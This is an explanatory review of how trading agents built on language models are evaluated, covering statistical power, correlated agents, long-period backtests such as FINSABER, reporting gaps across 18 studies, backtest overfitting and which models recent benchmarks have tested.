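If the agent pays Kalshi's taker fee of 1.75 cents, its 3-cent edge falls to 1.25 cents, and it takes 6,400 outcomes to show that it makes a profit. Detecting an edge of 10 cents before fees would take 100 outcomes.

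A test needs more contracts when their outcomes are correlated. If contracts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, a test that would need 1,100 independent contracts needs about 4,100.

### Agents that trade alike

Adding agents to a test strengthens the evidence less than their number suggests, because they trade in the same market and often make the same choices. In the memecoin fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, all the agents ran on the same model. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of coins held by both divided by the number held by either, rose from 30% to 47% over three weeks. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold the same coin within ten minutes.

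The formula for related bets also applies to agents. If the returns of 3,454 agents have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, their average is about as informative as the average of 10 independent agents. Testing many agents can still show how users' settings affect the agents' behavior, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would make money in another month.

Different models can also share exposures. If 20 agents all hold technology stocks, a good month for technology raises all their returns, and the tester may mistake one lucky month for 20 independent successes.

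### What adds information

| Added evidence | What it helps to measure | Can a live run supply it? | Can a replay supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of one agent | Chance in the model's answers | Only if the runs start together | Yes, at any time |
| More periods | How far the result depends on one market | Only by waiting | Yes, but the model may remember older periods |
| Paired comparisons | The difference between two agents in the same market | Yes, if they trade at the same time | Yes, including with later models |
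| Scores for single decisions | Whether the agent's choices beat random ones | Yes | Yes |

Repeated runs with different seeds measure only one source of luck. In rta-bench-1, two such runs ended 5.2 points apart on average, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points if the returns follow a normal distribution. Showing that one model earns 3 points more than another in the same replayed year would then take about 19 runs of each. But more runs in a rising market cannot show what the agent would do in a crash because, as Xu and colleagues point out, reruns don't create new market histories.

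KellyBench shows that a few more runs can change a ranking. Developments Today's *A new benchmark puts model reasoning into an unforgiving setting* describes the first release, which had three runs per model. Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average loss of 11%, and GPT-5.4 lost 13.6%. GPT-5.4 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 when each model had five runs.

Paired comparisons remove the luck that two agents share. If each agent's return has a standard error of 10 points and the returns have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 10 × √(2 × 0.1) ≈ 4.5 points. If the returns were uncorrelated, it would be about 14 points.

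Even with paired runs, profits are hard to compare. Wang ran 18 pairs, each with one run that included headlines and one that didn't, and the interval for the difference in return was about 6 percentage points wide. At that level of noise, detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 170 pairs. Changes in behavior are much easier to detect. For example, the instruction to hold 30% in cash reduced the share of the agent's portfolio in stocks in all six pairs.

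A run contains many decisions but only one final return, so scoring each decision uses more of the data. The 91 runs of rta-bench-1 contain 9,101 purchases and sales. On average, these decisions did 0.10% worse over five days than the S&P 500 fund SPY, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. An average advantage of much more than 0.1% per decision is therefore unlikely. The decisions fall on only about 145 days, and Wang counts all decisions on one day as a single cluster, so the interval is wider than it would be if the decisions were independent.

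A tester can also score how an agent works, whether or not it makes money. In their live test of April and May 2026, Zhao and colleagues gave separate scores for using tools, using memory, following rules and working in a team. GPT-5.4 scored highest on tools, Grok 4.20 on memory, Gemini 3.1 Pro on rules and DeepSeek-V3.2 on teamwork. GPT-5.4 had the lowest teamwork score of the four models that received one. A month of trading produces many observations for such scores, but a high score doesn't show that the agent will earn more.

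### Two decades of backtests

Most published agents were tested for short periods on a few famous stocks. FinMem was tested for six months on five stocks, and TradingAgents for three months on three. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a framework called FINSABER that extends such backtests to 2004 to 2024 and more than 100 stocks. They tested FinMem and FinAgent, which decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a stock. Both used GPT-4o mini in the long tests.

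The original results were hard to reproduce even in the original period, from October 2022 to April 2023. The FinMem paper reported a gain of 62% on Tesla. In the new runs, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o mini and 5% with GPT-4o, while holding the stock lost 20%. On Microsoft, the reported gain was 23%. In the new runs, FinMem lost 7% with GPT-4o mini and gained 13% with GPT-4o, while holding the stock gained 21%.

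Li, Kim and colleagues also argue that extending a test by two months can reverse its result, citing FinMem's return on Microsoft, which goes from +23% to −22%. But the two figures come from different papers, and Microsoft's stock rose by about 9% in the extra two months. Differences in how the researchers ran the agent probably explain more of the reversal than the longer period.

For the main test, FINSABER picks new stocks each year from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including those that later left the stock market. This avoids choosing companies because they are successful today. The table gives average results for stocks picked at random and for stocks with strong recent gains. ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts a price from its past prices.

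| Strategy | Yearly return, random stocks | Sharpe ratio | Yearly return, recent winners | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 | 9.9% | 0.38 |
| ARIMA | 6.9% | 0.26 | 13.3% | 0.54 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 | 14.0% | 0.10 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 | 3.6% | 0.03 |

FinAgent earned the most on recent winners, but with a much lower Sharpe ratio than buying and holding. In paired tests, buying and holding performed significantly better than both agents. These tests may overstate how certain that result is, because stocks tend to rise and fall together within a year.

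Neither agent had a significant alpha, but this is weaker evidence than you would expect from two decades of data. FinAgent's alpha was 6.6% a year on recent winners and −0.2% on stocks with small price swings, yet the p-values (the probability of a result at least that far from zero by luck alone) were almost the same, at 0.35 and 0.37. These p-values look like averages over many short regressions, and a single year is too short to detect an alpha of 6.6%.

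The agents also did worse than buying and holding in both rising and falling markets. Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents are too cautious when prices rise and too aggressive when prices fall. They count a year as a falling market if the S&P 500 lost at least 20%, which happened only in 2008, so their conclusion about falling markets is based on one crash.

GPT-4o mini had probably read about most of these years in training, which should have helped the agents, so their poor results are more convincing. But the results cover only two agent designs and one small model from 2024. Li, Kim and colleagues also conclude that larger models don't reliably trade better, but the only comparison they report is between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on four stocks over six months.

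### What 18 studies reported

In a November 2026 review, Xu and colleagues assessed whether 18 published studies give readers enough information to judge their results. They checked each study against six requirements, making 108 judgments. Some requirements don't apply to every study, since the 18 include market simulators and proposals without trading results.

| Requirement | Studies it applies to | Fully met | Partly met | Nothing reported |
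|---|---|---|---|---|
| When each kind of information became available, and when orders filled | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| A training cutoff before the test for every model, or a similar control | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the study chose its assets and treated those that left the market | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Commission and at least one other trading cost | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| A safeguard against picking the luckiest setup, and at least three full runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
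| Separate results for at least two market periods | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The last row is uncertain because the review's table lists six studies that meet the requirement, but according to its text only four do, and FinCon and TiMi meet it only partly. Of ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test lasting a year or more.

Xu and colleagues judged what researchers reported and did not rerun their agents, so a study can fail a requirement and still be correct. They chose the 18 studies by hand to cover different designs, so the counts don't describe the whole field. In the larger survey by Xia and colleagues, 47 of 80 studies stated their trading costs and 48 reported some control for companies that had left the market. These shares are higher partly because the survey's requirements are looser.

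Xu and colleagues use Ye, Han and colleagues' reproduction of TradingAgents to show why costs matter. Over one year and five stocks, costs cut the portfolio's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, from 0.43 to 0.22. The published figures are not detailed enough to recalculate the ratio or check every cost.

Neither Sharpe ratio, 0.43 or 0.22, is good evidence of a profit. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured over T years has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, or about 1 after one year. Distinguishing 0.43 from zero at two standard errors would take about 22 years of data, and distinguishing 0.22 from zero would take about 83.

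### Tuning an agent to a replay

Testers can run a replay many times, and each attempt is another chance to get a good result by luck. According to Xu and colleagues, for example, FinMem's developers chose the agent's attitude to risk based on its return in the test period itself. Testers can fit an agent to a replay in this way even if the harness leaks no future data and the model has memorized nothing about the period.

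Suppose a tester tries four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times. If all 12 are equally good and single runs have the standard deviation of 4.6 points estimated above, the best of the 60 runs will be about 11 points above the true average. If the tester averages the five runs of each combination and picks the best average, it is expected to be about 3 points too high. The tester should therefore report every attempt, including the abandoned ones.

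One measure of the problem is the probability of backtest overfitting, which is how often the setup that did best on half of the data ranks below the median on the other half. To estimate it, the tester divides the period into blocks, picks the best setup on half of them, checks its rank on the rest, and repeats this for every way of splitting the blocks in half. If the setups differ only by luck, the winner ranks below the median about half the time.

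Another method, the deflated Sharpe ratio, compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with the highest one expected from the same number of unskilled trials. Both methods need records that most studies don't keep, and Xu and colleagues found no study in their sample that had used either.

The simplest protection against choosing a setup that was merely lucky is to choose it on one set of periods and test it once on another. Public benchmarks make this difficult because many people can tune their agents on the same data. A live run provides new data that nobody could have tuned on, but someone can still start 20 live agents and publish only the best.

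### What a loss proves

Many traders compete to profit from public information, so prices usually reflect it soon after it appears. This is the efficient market hypothesis, and Li, Kim and colleagues consider their results consistent with it. If prices already reflect all the news, an agent that understands the news perfectly will still earn only the return on the risks it takes, minus its costs. Trailing the market by a few percentage points is therefore weak evidence of incompetence.

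Beating the market for a short time is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose one agent in 20 has a true alpha of 5 points a year and the others have none. After a year, one of the 20 agents shows an alpha of 10 points. With a standard error of 7.2 points, a skilled agent is about twice as likely as an unskilled one to produce this result, so the chance that this agent is skilled rises from 5% to only about 10%. An alpha of −5 points would lower the chance to about 2.5%.

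Some losses do reveal poor decisions, because traders can avoid excessive risks even in an efficient market. In the 2026 fleet of agents trading perpetual futures that Barton and colleagues studied, only 3% of 6,400 closed positions ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74% of the money lost on losing trades. Agents that followed price trends and had the highest setting for trading activity held about 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Trend-following agents with lower activity settings had no liquidations in 411 positions.

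Barton and colleagues also criticize the agents for giving up gains. About 43% of positions were at least 3% ahead at some point within a day, and half of those closed at a loss. This is weaker evidence of bad judgment, because a volatile price often rises by 3% before it falls, and nobody can identify the peak in advance.

It is fairer to compare an agent with an unskilled trader who has the same costs, number of trades and stakes. An agent that loses much more than this trader is choosing badly, and one that loses about the same has no edge. KellyBench also uses a rubric to grade an agent's methods separately from its profit.

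### Which models the tests cover

| Test | Market dates | Some of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench | August to October 2025 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Prediction Arena, main run | January to March 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| KellyBench | 2023–24 football season, replayed | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| LiveMACE | April to May 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| World Cup test | June to July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
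| ForecastGym | September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| rta-bench-1 | 2020, 2022 and January to November 2026, replayed | GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

The strongest public models in December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) seem to have no published trading results. The closest evidence comes from their predecessors. GPT-6 Astra forecast about as well as Polymarket in FABench but did not trade, and Claude Fable 5 did no better than two Qwen3.7 models in the replay by Barton and colleagues.

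The older results may be a poor guide to what current models can do. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-best average return in KellyBench. In ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, it scored 0.50% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*).

Newer models have also done well at running a simulated business. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026) describes CEO-Bench, a Princeton test in which an agent manages a start-up for 500 days with $1 million. The agent sets prices and budgets, and has to use sales, complaints and other feedback to infer what 26 groups of customers want. Most models ended with less cash than they started with, but Claude Fable 5 finished the better of its two runs with $47 million.

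An agent that can do this might avoid many of the mistakes in KellyBench, such as writing a staking program and never using it, but it would not necessarily beat a market. Other traders in a market can use the same news and models, and their trades move prices before the agent's order arrives, whereas the simulated customers don't learn to outbid the agent.
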